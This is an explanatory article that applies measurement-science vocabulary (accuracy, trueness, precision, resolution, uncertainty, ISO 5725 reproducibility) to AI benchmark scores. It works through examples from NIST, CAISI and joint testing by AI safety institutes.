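# Accuracy, precision and resolution in AI evaluations: what measurement science shows

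## What do accuracy, trueness, precision and resolution mean?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a tester gives the model and marks, usually summarizing the results in one score. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and safety teams consult them when deciding whether a model has acquired a dangerous skill. Both treat the score as a measurement, and a measurement can be flawed in several different ways.

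Metrology, the science of measurement, defines these terms in the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM), which is compiled by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a group of eight international organisations for measurement, standards and science. Most of the definitions below come from OIML's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012), the third edition as issued by one of the eight, the International Organization of Legal Metrology. It assumes that measurement works on the same basic principles in physics, chemistry, laboratory medicine, biology and engineering. It does not list AI testing, so each term needs checking before it is applied there.

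### Three bathroom scales

Suppose a person weighs exactly 70.0 kg and owns three bathroom scales. Scale A reads 72.0 every time. Scale B's readings vary between 68 and 72, and five weighings in a row give 68, 71, 70, 72 and 69. Scale C displays weight only to the nearest 5 kg, so it shows 70 for any weight between 67.5 and 72.5.

The *measurand* is the quantity the person wants to find. Here it is body weight, which needs to be specified further because weight in clothes after dinner and weight undressed before breakfast are different quantities. Two people who haven't agreed on which one they mean can both measure carefully and still disagree.

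*Error* is the measured value minus a reference value, here the true 70.0 kg. Every reading on scale A has an error of +2.0 kg. The errors of scale B's five readings are −2, +1, 0, +2 and −1 kg. Metrologists split error into a systematic part, which stays constant or changes predictably when someone repeats the measurement, and a random part, which changes unpredictably. Scale A has only the systematic part and scale B only the random one. An ordinary scale has both. If it consistently reads 2 kg too high and random variation adds another 1 kg this morning, it shows 73 kg and the error is 3 kg.

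An estimate of the systematic error is called *bias*, so scale A has a bias of +2.0 kg. Bias reduces *trueness*, which is how close the average of an infinite number of repeated readings would come to the reference value. In practice, people use the average of a large number of readings instead. Scale B has good trueness, since its five readings average exactly 70.0.

*Precision* is how close repeated readings are to one another, regardless of the true value. Metrologists usually express it as imprecision, using the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a reading from the average. For scale B, the squared distances from the average are 4, 1, 0, 4 and 1, which add up to 10. Dividing by 4 (one less than the number of readings) gives 2.5, and the square root of that is about 1.6 kg. For scale A, the standard deviation is zero. Scale A is therefore perfectly precise but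 always wrong, and repeated weighing on it can't reveal the error. Averaging more readings gradually reduces the error for scale B, but not for scale A.

A precision figure means little unless the reader knows what stayed the same between readings. *Repeatability* is precision when the same people repeat the same procedure with the same equipment, in the same place, within a short time. *Reproducibility* is precision when the places, operators and measuring systems differ. *Intermediate precision* falls between the two, because the procedure and place stay fixed but the repeats span a longer period, and people or equipment may change. For example, weighing someone five times in quick succession on one scale tests its repeatability. Weighing the same person on a dozen neighbours' scales tests reproducibility, and the spread will almost certainly be wider, because bias that is constant on one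 scale differs from scale to scale. ISO 5725, a standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives a formula for separating the scatter between laboratories from the scatter within them.

*Resolution* is the smallest change in the measured quantity that visibly changes the reading. Scale C does well on every other test here, since it shows 70 with zero error and repeated weighings agree perfectly. But its reading stays the same when a person slims from 72 kg to 68 kg. The contents list in JCGM's *VIM definitions with informative annotations*, the online version of the vocabulary, places resolution among the properties of measuring devices, and accuracy, trueness and precision in the chapter on measurement. This division makes sense because a shopper can see scale C's resolution from its display but has to weigh things on it to find its bias or scatter.

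An *influence quantity* is something other than the measurand that changes the reading, such as a thick carpet under the scale. The VIM's example is measuring a metal rod with a micrometer, a tool for measuring small lengths. The micrometer's temperature is an influence quantity because it affects the reading without changing the rod's length. The rod's temperature changes its actual length and may belong in the definition of the measurand ("length at 20 °C"). The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), the JCGM's companion volume, uses the term more loosely and counts both temperatures as influence quantities.

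### Why error and uncertainty differ

All of this depended on knowing that the person weighs 70.0 kg. Someone at home doesn't know their true weight, so if scale B reads 71 kg, they can't tell that the error is +1 kg. Finding the error requires a trustworthy reference, such as a standard weight.

The person can instead state the *measurement uncertainty*, which OIML defines as a "non-negative parameter characterizing the dispersion" of the values that someone attributes to the measurand, given the information used. The owner of scale B, who has seen its readings scatter by about 1.6 kg, can report 71 kg with a standard uncertainty of 1.6 kg. A true weight of 80 kg would then be surprising, but 70 or 72 kg would not. An error is a single signed number for one reading, and it is mostly unknown. The uncertainty has no sign and depends on what the person knows, so it can change even when nobody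 uses the scale.

An error can be much smaller or much larger than the stated uncertainty. Scale B's third reading, 70, has an error of zero but the same 1.6 kg uncertainty as the others. The owner of scale A, who sees 72.0 every morning and has never tried the scale with a known weight, might put the uncertainty at 0.1 kg. The actual error is 2 kg, twenty times that. The stated uncertainty is too small because it covers only the scatter; a proper one also includes components for systematic effects, including the possibility that the scale reads too high. If the owner later discovers the offset and subtracts 2 kg, that is a *correction*, and any remaining doubt about its size goes into the uncertainty.

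The introduction to the VIM describes two philosophies behind the pair of words. In the older "Error Approach", a quantity has one true value and the aim is to get as close to it as possible. Random and systematic errors are treated separately, with no rule for combining them into a total. In the "Uncertainty Approach", which goes back to a 1980 recommendation, the metrologist sorts the components of uncertainty by how they were estimated (Type A from the statistics of repeated readings, Type B from any other information) and combines them all as variances. The result is a range of reasonable values. No instrument can narrow that range to a single value, because the definition of the measurand has limited detail. For example, if the definition of "body weight" doesn't specify a time of day, no scale can determine whether the morning or the evening figure is right. Metrologists call this lower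 limit on uncertainty *definitional uncertainty*.

### The disagreement over "accuracy"

Accuracy is the word most people would reach for first, and it is the one on which the standards disagree.

The VIM defines accuracy as the closeness of a measured value to a true value. Accuracy is "not a quantity" and has no numerical value, but one measurement can be more accurate than another if its error is smaller. By this definition, scale B's third reading, 70, is more accurate than scale A's 72.0, and scale B's fourth reading, 72, is just as accurate as scale A's.

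ISO 5725, whose first part dates from 1994, is titled "Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results". As the brackets indicate, ISO treats accuracy as an umbrella term covering trueness and precision. Müller-Schöll (2020), in *Accuracy*, a review by a metrologist at the balance maker Mettler-Toledo, compares the ISO concept to fruit, with trueness and precision as apples and pears. In the VIM, accuracy is on the same level as precision, so a result can be accurate without being precise. Some of the confusion arises because accuracy once meant only what metrologists now call trueness, and many people still use it that way.

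Müller-Schöll shows that ISO 5725 and the VIM are each internally inconsistent. ISO 5725 formally defines accuracy for a single test result, almost as the VIM does, and only a note extends it to sets of results, where random and systematic components combine. The VIM defines accuracy by error alone, but a note under the definition relates it to both trueness and precision. In 2016 the JCGM acknowledged in an online annotation that people apply the word to a single value, a set of values and an instrument, and advised them to say which they mean.

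The ISO reading also combines two different kinds of quantity. Trueness is expressed as a bias, which is a difference (+2.0 kg for scale A), and precision as a standard deviation, which is a spread. The accuracy of one reading is also a difference, 72.0 minus 70.0, and a difference plus a spread is not a meaningful number. The mean squared error legitimately combines the two by adding the bias squared to the variance (the standard deviation squared), but computing it requires the true value, which nobody has. The terms also apply at different stages. A laboratory establishes trueness and precision while validating a method, by running it many times against a reference. Accuracy concerns the single result the laboratory later gives a customer, and a property of one result can hardly consist of two properties of a long series. Some ISO documents equate accuracy with uncertainty, which fails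 for a similar reason, because an uncertainty describes a range of values and accuracy is the distance of one value from the truth.

Müller-Schöll takes the opposite view of the single result. Even one reading comes from a population of possible readings, and someone who knows the spread of that population can attribute it to the single reading too. The review therefore proposes to keep accuracy as a combination of trueness and dispersion. Users could combine the two with whatever formula suits their purpose, provided they compare only figures from the same formula.

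By mean squared error, scale A scores 2.0² + 0 = 4.0 and scale B scores 0 + 2.5 = 2.5, so scale B is more accurate. But a person on a diet, who cares only about the change from one week to the next, would do better with scale A, since subtracting one reading from another cancels the 2 kg. The better scale therefore depends on the purpose, which a single figure for accuracy doesn't show. The arithmetical objection is much weaker where a good reference exists, because the mean squared error is then easy to compute, but it still holds where there is none, as with most AI benchmarks. Referring to trueness or precision separately avoids the dispute.

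### The fourth edition of the vocabulary

JCGM's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2021) was the first committee draft of a successor to the third edition. The second, JCGM's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2023), drew more than 750 comments. According to JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the minutes for 23 January, the committee then agreed to send a final draft to its member organisations, with six months to vote on publication. Voters could still ask for editorial changes, but substantive ones would wait for a later edition. ISO scheduled its own ballot for 21 April to 14 July 2026, according to the cover of its draft, ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026). ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology* (2007), the ISO printing of the third edition, stayed in force while the draft was out but was marked as due for revision.

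The draft is neutral between the two philosophies. It broadens the definitions of error, accuracy and trueness so that they rest on a reference value, and treats a true value as one special kind of reference. This is convenient for AI testing because nobody can look up a model's true ability, but people might agree on a reference. The draft also has a new chapter on nominal properties, which have a kind but no size, such as the colour of a paint sample.

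The JCGM's working group on uncertainty proposed redefining measurement uncertainty in everyday terms, as the doubt that remains about the measurand after measurement. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM, 2025) described the aim as clarity across disciplines. Opponents replied that the change would replace a mathematical object with a state of mind. At a joint webinar in July 2025, about 450 people gave an opinion. Two-thirds favoured the new wording, but half also wanted more justification for it, so the result is hard to interpret. The group responsible for the vocabulary kept the old definition, under which uncertainty is a number.

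### The parts of a benchmark run

In a hypothetical but typical evaluation, a laboratory has written 200 short-answer chemistry questions, called *items*. Software called the *harness* sends the items to the *model* one at a time with a line of instructions, limits each reply to a set number of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and collects the replies. A *grader*, here a program with an answer key, marks each reply as a pass or a fail. The model passes 150 items, so its *score* is 75%.

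| Term | Bathroom scale | Benchmark run |
|---|---|---|
| Thing under measurement | The person | The model |
| Measurand | Body weight, undressed, before breakfast | Share of questions of this kind that the model answers correctly under stated conditions |
| Measuring system | The scale | Items, harness and grader together |
| Measured value | 72.0 kg | 75% |
| Influence quantity | Carpet under the scale | Wording of the instructions, cap on reply length |
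| Source of random error | Play in the mechanism | Chance in the model's choice of words |
| Source of bias | A zero point 2 kg too high | Wrong entries in the answer key |
| Repeatability | Same scale, same morning | Same team, same harness, same day |
| Reproducibility | The neighbours' scales | Other laboratories with their own harnesses |
| Resolution | 5 kg on scale C | Half a percentage point |

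The number of items sets the resolution. With 200 items, the smallest possible change in the score is 1/200, or half a percentage point. That is finer than most people need, but a half-point gap between two models may not be real. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a second run might give 147 passes (73.5%) and a third 152 (76%). The score's resolution is then finer than the variation between runs, as it would be if scale B showed its readings to the gram.

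Suppose that six entries in the answer key are wrong, and that the model answers all six of those questions correctly every time. It should have 156 passes but gets 150. The bias is −3 percentage points, and a thousand further runs will reproduce it. Bathroom scale A adds 2 kg to everybody, so it still ranks people correctly. By contrast, the faulty key lowers a strong model's score by three points but doesn't change the score of a weak model that would have missed those six questions anyway. The bias of a benchmark can depend on which model is being tested, so subtracting one score from another will not reliably remove it.

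Passing or failing is a nominal property, which the third edition expressly excludes from measurement, but the same entry includes counting entities as a form of measurement. Each verdict by the grader is therefore a classification, while the total of 150 passes is a quantity with a value and an uncertainty. Mistakes can occur in both the classifying and the counting.

### Accuracy in machine learning

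In machine learning, accuracy is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions, a usage that belongs to classification. A program that sorts X-rays into fractured and unfractured is a crude measuring instrument, and its output for each X-ray either matches the reference label or does not. Two labels cannot be nearly equal, so closeness of agreement becomes yes or no, and the natural summary over many X-rays is the share that match. When it describes the program as an instrument, this kind of accuracy is recognisably related to the metrological term.

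In a benchmark, by contrast, the model is what is being measured, and the items, harness and grader are the instrument. The 75% is a measurement result, and calling it the model's "accuracy" doesn't tell the reader how accurate that result is. With the faulty key, it is an inaccurate measurement of a model that got 78% right. The key gives the correct answer to every item except for six errors, but there is no similar reference for the correct score. "Share correct" is a clumsier name for the 75%, but it implies nothing about the quality of the measurement.

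"Precision" also has a different meaning in classification, where it is the fraction of flagged cases that were flagged correctly. If a program marks 50 X-rays as fractured and is right about 40 of them, its precision is 80%, regardless of how much the result would vary on a second run. "Reproducibility" often means that another team can rerun published code and get the published number, which is a yes-or-no result, whereas a metrologist expects a standard deviation. The JCGM's uncertainty group held a workshop on AI in November 2025, and the JCGM minutes list the need for terminology that both AI and metrology recognise among the workshop's conclusions.

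## What quantity does a benchmark score estimate?

For the chemistry benchmark, the measurand was the share of "questions of this kind" that the model answers correctly "under stated conditions". Both phrases are vague. "Questions of this kind" could mean the 200 in the file, or all the chemistry questions that someone could have written instead. The conditions include the wording of the prompt, the tools the model may use and the number of attempts it gets. Until the tester settles these points, the score of 75% could be an estimate of several different quantities. Keller, Steed and Bergman write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that many AI evaluations are reported without a precise statement of what they measured. They were writing for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models within the US National Institute of Standards and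 Technology (NIST).

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) defines two quantities. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed items in the benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on all potential items similar to those. In both terms, "accuracy" means the share of items answered correctly.

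People who quote a score usually want generalized accuracy. If a model answers 430 of 500 questions correctly, they expect the result to hold for other questions. Hardly anyone cares about those 500 in particular, as the Stanford AIMS Lab textbook chapter *Validity* points out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) mentions two exceptions: a driving theory test with published questions, where the learner only has to know the listed answers, and a set of important open problems, which are worth solving for their own sake.

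Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different intervals because they have different sources of uncertainty. If a model always gives the same answer to the same item, one run measures its benchmark accuracy exactly. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain, because the model might have scored higher or lower on an equally good set of other items. Wang calls the variation between runs on the same items *prediction noise*, which affects estimates of both quantities, and the variation due to the choice of items *data noise*, which affects only estimates of generalized accuracy.

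Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares three ways of computing a 95% confidence interval for GPQA-Diamond. The usual method divides the standard deviation of the item scores by the square root of the number of items. The resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it counts differences between items as uncertainty even though benchmark accuracy concerns a fixed set of items. Running several trials per item, with a separate formula for each quantity, gave narrower intervals for both. A statistical model of the items, explained below, narrowed the interval for generalized accuracy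 further. All three methods gave similar accuracy estimates.

### An example with 198 items

GPQA-Diamond has 198 items. Suppose a model always solves 150 of them, never solves 30, and solves each of the other 18 half the time. It will pass 150 + 9 = 159 items on average, so its expected score is 159/198, or 80.3%.

Only the 18 coin-flip items can change the score from one run to the next. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance of a fair coin flip is ½ × ½ = 0.25, so the variance of the total is 18 × 0.25 = 4.5. The square root is 2.1 passes, or 1.1 percentage points on a 198-item test. This is the standard error for benchmark accuracy, the typical distance between the score from one run and the expected score. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.1 points, on either side of the score.

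To estimate generalized accuracy, we treat the 198 items as a random sample from a larger population. The model passes a randomly chosen item with probability 0.803, so the variance of a single item's score is 0.803 × 0.197 = 0.158. Dividing by 198 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.8 percentage points and a 95% interval of ±5.5 points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits this variance into two parts. The variance between items, here the variance of the 198 success rates (150 ones, 30 zeros and 18 halves), is 0.135. The average variance within an item is 4.5/198 = 0.023. Averaging several runs divides the within-item part by the number of runs but doesn't affect the between-item part. Even with endless reruns, the standard error would therefore be the square root of 0.135/198, or 2.6 points.

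| Runs of all 198 items | Standard error for benchmark accuracy | Standard error for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 points | 2.8 points |
| 4 | 0.5 points | 2.7 points |
| Endless | 0 | 2.6 points |

A tester who wanted a standard error of 1.1 points for generalized accuracy would need about 1,400 items. Reruns help more when a model's answers vary more from run to run. They can remove at most a seventh of the variance here, but up to two-thirds in Miller's example, where success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

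Two models can therefore differ in benchmark accuracy without a detectable difference in generalized accuracy. In an example from Wang, model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52, and neither ever changes its answers. B is better on those 100 questions, and rerunning the test would give the same scores. But a model that can answer half of all such questions would typically score between about 45 and 55 on a new set of 100, so a lead of 2 is very weak evidence that B is better at questions of this kind. NIST notes that pairs of real models can show the same pattern.

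Some benchmarks report only the variation between runs. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks for AI agents, for doing this and calls its confidence intervals incorrect. The intervals are too narrow if the score is read as an estimate of general command-line skill, but they would be the right kind for benchmark accuracy. Benchmark developers could avoid much of this problem by stating which quantity the score estimates.

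### What the wider population contains

Miller calls the wider population of questions a hypothetical, infinite and unseen "super-population". Nobody has a list of all possible science questions from which to draw 198 at random. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that 27.0% used convenience sampling (taking items that were easy to obtain) and only 17.1% used random or stratified sampling. For example, a benchmark might reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. AIME's setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is weak evidence of how the model would do with larger numbers.

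The 2.8-point standard error measures only the uncertainty from randomly sampling items. If the items came from a source that doesn't represent the population the reader has in mind, the score is a biased estimate for that population, and the standard error doesn't include that bias. It is probably safest to interpret generalized accuracy narrowly, as performance on further items that the same people would have produced by the same procedure. Whether those items test the skill named in the benchmark's title is a question of construct validity, which no standard error measures.

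Random sampling can also fail because items come in groups. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. For one Anthropic model, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 points when allowing for the grouping.

The choice of task population can matter more than any of this arithmetic. CAISI (2026) found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, the model was about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were about two months old. Both findings could be correct, because the two sets of benchmarks represent different populations of tasks. CAISI's finding does have the advantage that CAISI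 committed to its overall suite in advance and didn't choose benchmarks by their results.

### How the mixed model works

Keller and colleagues also estimate generalized accuracy with a *generalized linear mixed model* (GLMM). GLMMs are standard in other fields, but few AI evaluators use them. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a guide and software package from the UK AI Security Institute, sets out the same family of methods for AI evaluations.

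The method treats one answer to one item as the toss of a weighted coin, which lands on "correct" with some unknown probability. Probabilities are awkward to add and subtract because they can't go below 0 or above 1, so the method converts them to log-odds, which have no limits. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. An even chance has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0.

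In the simplest version, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the model's ability minus the item's difficulty. If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, 95% if it is three units higher, and 27% if it is one unit lower.

Each item's difficulty is then a random draw from a distribution, usually a bell curve, whose width the software estimates from the data. These draws are the "random effects" that make the statistical model "mixed". The difficulties of items that nobody has written yet come from the same distribution, so the analyst finds generalized accuracy by averaging the chance of success over that distribution. Suppose an AI model has ability 3, and a third of the items have difficulty 0, a third 2 and a third 4. Its chances of success are 95%, 73% and 27%, so its generalized accuracy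 is 65%. That is lower than its 73% chance on an item of average difficulty, so the analyst can't use the average difficulty alone.

The same structure can have more layers, with repeated answers inside items, items inside topics and topics inside broader domains. Luettgau and colleagues estimate all the layers together, so a low score on one reasoning benchmark slightly lowers the estimate for another. This *partial pooling* makes estimates from small samples more stable, even with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. The drawback is that the estimate for one test depends partly on the other tests in the analysis.

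*Item response theory* (IRT), developed for human exams, uses the same ability-minus-difficulty formula. *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) describes IRT models as mixed models in which the random effect is the quantity of interest. CAISI used the simplest IRT model to combine 16 benchmarks across 35 models into one scale, on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 ± 28. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving. The method can also estimate missing results. CAISI used it to estimate DeepSeek's score of 32% on a set of hacking challenges from a subset of the results.

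#### What it reveals about the items

A mixed model separates variation between items from variation within them. A group of models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard: "Penguins in a Table", which consists of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is logically valid. The models were more consistent when they repeated a penguin question than a logic question, but their performance varied more from item to item on the penguin questions. At the extremes, a model could score 83% by always solving 83% of the items and never solving the rest, or by solving every item 83% of the time. The total variance for a single run is 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.14 in both cases, so the score and its usual error bar can't distinguish them.

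The difficulty estimates for GPQA-Diamond showed that chemistry questions were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions. A population of questions with more chemistry would therefore give lower generalized accuracy. Median difficulty for the models was almost the same whether the question writers had labeled the questions hard undergraduate, hard graduate or expert level. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for language models, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people.

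#### What it assumes

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The simplest version assumes that a single number describes a model's ability, and that success on one item is independent of success on another, given the model's ability and the items' difficulties. It also assumes a shape for the distribution of difficulties. A single bell curve, for example, would fit the difficulties poorly if the chemistry items formed a separate cluster of hard questions.

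Analysts can check some of this by plotting the estimated difficulties and reading the items with extreme values in case the answer key is wrong. Luettgau and colleagues recommend fitting several rival models and comparing how well each should predict new data. NIST reports that, with both real and simulated data, a well-specified mixed model gave about the same estimates of generalized accuracy as the simpler methods.

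In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested how well methods for fitting item response models work on data that look like AI benchmark results. Exams have many candidates and relatively few questions, whereas a benchmark often has a few dozen models and thousands of items, and the models' abilities may fall into clusters. Across 18,000 simulated conditions based on six real benchmarks, the classical fitting methods could become too slow for large benchmarks. Faster methods could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed. Since NIST had 22 models, its finding about chemistry as a whole, which averages over many items, is probably more reliable than its difficulty estimate for any single question.

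The meaning of "ability" also depends on the version of IRT. More elaborate versions give each item a *discrimination*, which measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. *Position* (2025) explains that two models with the same share correct can then receive different abilities, because their mistakes fall on different items. In these versions, ability is a separate measurand from the share correct. CAISI's version has no discrimination term, so two models with equal totals on the same equally weighted items would receive the same ability.

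### Definitional uncertainty in a model's score

The second loose phrase was "under stated conditions". Leaving the conditions open creates definitional uncertainty, as leaving out the time of day does for body weight. JCGM notes that any change in the detail of the definition changes the amount of this uncertainty. "The model's score on GPQA-Diamond" has a great deal of it, because the score has no single true value until someone specifies the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the amount of computing the model may use.

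Changing a model's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it picks its words, can change the quantity a benchmark score estimates. Testers sometimes set it to zero to get steadier results. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of answering an item correctly ranges evenly from one-third to 1, so its expected score is 67%. At zero temperature, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets an item right only if that chance is above one-half, and it scores 75%. The model and items are the same, and both scores are correct for the temperatures used.

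CAISI tends to report lower scores than other evaluators on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix faults in real software. CAISI thinks this is likely due to differences in the system prompt, the token budget and the *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Stanford AIMS Lab suggests treating the model and its scaffold together as the thing being measured, since search strategy and recovery from errors contribute substantially to the result. On that view, two evaluators with different scaffolds can both be right, because they measured different systems.

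*Best Practice* (2026), a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which represents nine countries and the European Union, gives a longer list of settings to record. The list includes reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before answering, and whether safeguards were on. It also includes the company that hosts the model, since hosts may use compressed versions or limit inputs to shorter lengths.

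Fixing all these settings defines the measurand precisely, just as "length at 20 °C" does for a metal rod, but also makes it narrower. A buyer cannot directly use a score at one token budget to predict performance at another. There is also no one obvious way to fix the settings for several models. Giving every model the same prompt measures how each responds to that prompt, while choosing the best prompt for each comes closer to measuring what each can do. The network's guide accepts either approach, depending on the purpose, but says the grading should always be the same.

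### Best-case, typical and every-time performance

Evaluators combine repeated attempts in several ways, each of which measures something different. The mean over attempts measures typical performance. *Pass@k* counts an item as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it measures best-case performance. A stricter rule requires all k attempts to succeed, so it measures whether the model succeeds every time. Scoring the majority answer tends to raise the score on items that the model usually gets right and lower it on items where the model usually gives the same wrong answer.

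Suppose the model from the 198-item example gets four independent attempts at each item. If it has a 50% chance of solving an item on each attempt, it has a 15/16 chance of solving that item at least once and a 1/16 chance of solving it all four times. A second model has the same average but has an 80.3% chance of solving each item on each attempt.

| Measure | 150 always, 30 never, 18 half the time | Every item 80.3% of the time |
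|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| At least one success in four | 84.3% | 99.8% |
| Four successes in four | 76.3% | 41.6% |

Best-case performance is the relevant quantity when one success is enough and the user can recognise it. An attacker, for example, can try an exploit many times and see whether it works. For similar reasons, when CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested hacking ability in 2026, they turned off the safeguards on US closed models to measure "maximal capabilities". The public versions have those safeguards on, so an ordinary user would see more refusals than the testers did.

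Measuring the best case also takes work on prompts and tools, and too little work biases the result downwards. This work needs its own items, because a prompt tuned on the questions used for the final score will appear better than it is. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests, as a starting point, using 70–80% of the items for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the reported score. With 198 items, that leaves about 40 to 59 for the reported score. At an expected score of 80.3%, one run would then have a standard error for generalized accuracy of 5 to 6 points, about twice as large as with all 198.

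Succeeding every time matters more when a person hands over a task without checking the result. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that an average success rate can be the same for an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks and one that fails at random. A user can learn which tasks to keep from the first agent, but the second could fail on any task. Their measure of *outcome consistency* takes each task's success rate p, computes (2p − 1)², and averages the results. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The first model in the table has a consistency of 0.91 and the second 0.37. Estimates from a few runs tend to be too high for tasks with inconsistent results. With five runs, a task with an even chance of success would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because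 five runs can't split equally between success and failure.

Rabanser and colleagues combined this with measures of how agents respond to rephrased instructions and tool failures, and of whether their stated confidence matches their results. They tested 15 models released over 24 months on two benchmarks. Average success rose noticeably, but overall reliability improved only slightly.

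## How much does a score change when the test is repeated?

A team that reruns its own test learns how much the score varies on its own set-up. Another laboratory, with a different harness and different computers, may get a score far from any of theirs. The ISO 5725 standard has a short formula that separates variation within a laboratory from variation between laboratories.

### The ISO 5725 model

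The standard treats each result, y, as the sum of three parts:

y = m + B + e

The general mean, m, is what a very large number of laboratories would get on average. B is the laboratory effect, the amount by which one laboratory's results run high or low, and it stays the same however often that laboratory repeats the test. The error within the laboratory, e, changes with every repetition. B and e are independent, so their variances add up:

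reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + repeatability variance

Suppose reruns at one laboratory have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the laboratories' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 3 points. A single result from a randomly chosen laboratory then has a standard deviation of √(1 + 9), or about 3.2 points. If that laboratory averages 100 reruns, the rerun standard deviation falls to 0.1 points, but the total falls only to about 3.0.

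The general mean, m, can be wrong. If every laboratory uses the same faulty answer key, the fault shifts m, but their results still agree.

The share of variation that comes from differences between laboratories depends on what they are measuring. Takeshita, Ikeuchi and Suzuki (2026), in *Statistical Evaluation of Measurement Precision in Linear Dose-Response Relationships via Interlaboratory Studies*, analysed tests by five laboratories on lung fluid from rats that had received nanomaterials through the windpipe. For one enzyme, the variance was 0.119 within laboratories and 1.35 between them, so differences between laboratories accounted for 92% of the total. For total protein, the variances were 0.086 and 0.025, so these differences accounted for only 23%. They also allowed for readings to rise more steeply with the dose in some laboratories than in others. The equivalent in AI testing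 is a laboratory whose set-up raises some models' scores and lowers others'.

### Three institutes and one model

Government institutes first made a comparison of this kind in October and November 2024, when the AI safety institutes of the US, the UK and Singapore each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They did so on behalf of the network that later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They chose old benchmarks that were probably saturated, because they wanted to learn about joint testing rather than about Llama. These included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension test that includes questions the passage doesn't answer. SQuAD2.0's F1 score gives partial credit for answers that share words with the reference answer.

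The scores below, in per cent, come from Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The last row is the sample standard deviation of the three scores above it.

| | GSM8K, first results | GSM8K, after debugging | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |
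| Spread between institutes | 3.4 | 0.9 | 4.7 |

On GSM8K, the US and Singapore institutes gave the model the same eight worked examples, yet their first results were 6.5 points apart. They shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's reply and in how many tokens the model could use for its reasoning. After they fixed these differences, their results were 0.2 points apart.

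The SQuAD2.0 prompts differed on purpose. Singapore gave basic instructions and four worked examples, while the UK gave only basic instructions. The US also gave no examples, but it told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. In an ISO 5725 study, all laboratories follow one written method, so the 4.7 points are better read as the effect of choosing a prompt than as a laboratory effect in the standard's sense, though readers can't tell which it is from the three published scores alone.

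The UK and US give their scores with a ± that nobody defines, and Singapore gives none. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, and the standard error for a random sample of that size is 0.6 points at a score of 94.8% and 0.5 points at 96.4%. The ± is therefore probably one standard error for the choice of problems. If so, it explains little of the disagreement, because all three institutes used the same benchmark and any luck in its selection of problems affected them all.

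The ± is still an upper limit on e, because the scatter between reruns is only one part of that standard error. On SQuAD2.0, the variance of the three results is about 22 and the squared ± values average 0.13, so differences between institutes account for more than 99% of the reproducibility variance. The share is 97% for the first GSM8K results and about 60% after debugging. A reader who expected other institutes' results to fall within "82.7 ± 0.3" would have underestimated the spread by a factor of more than ten.

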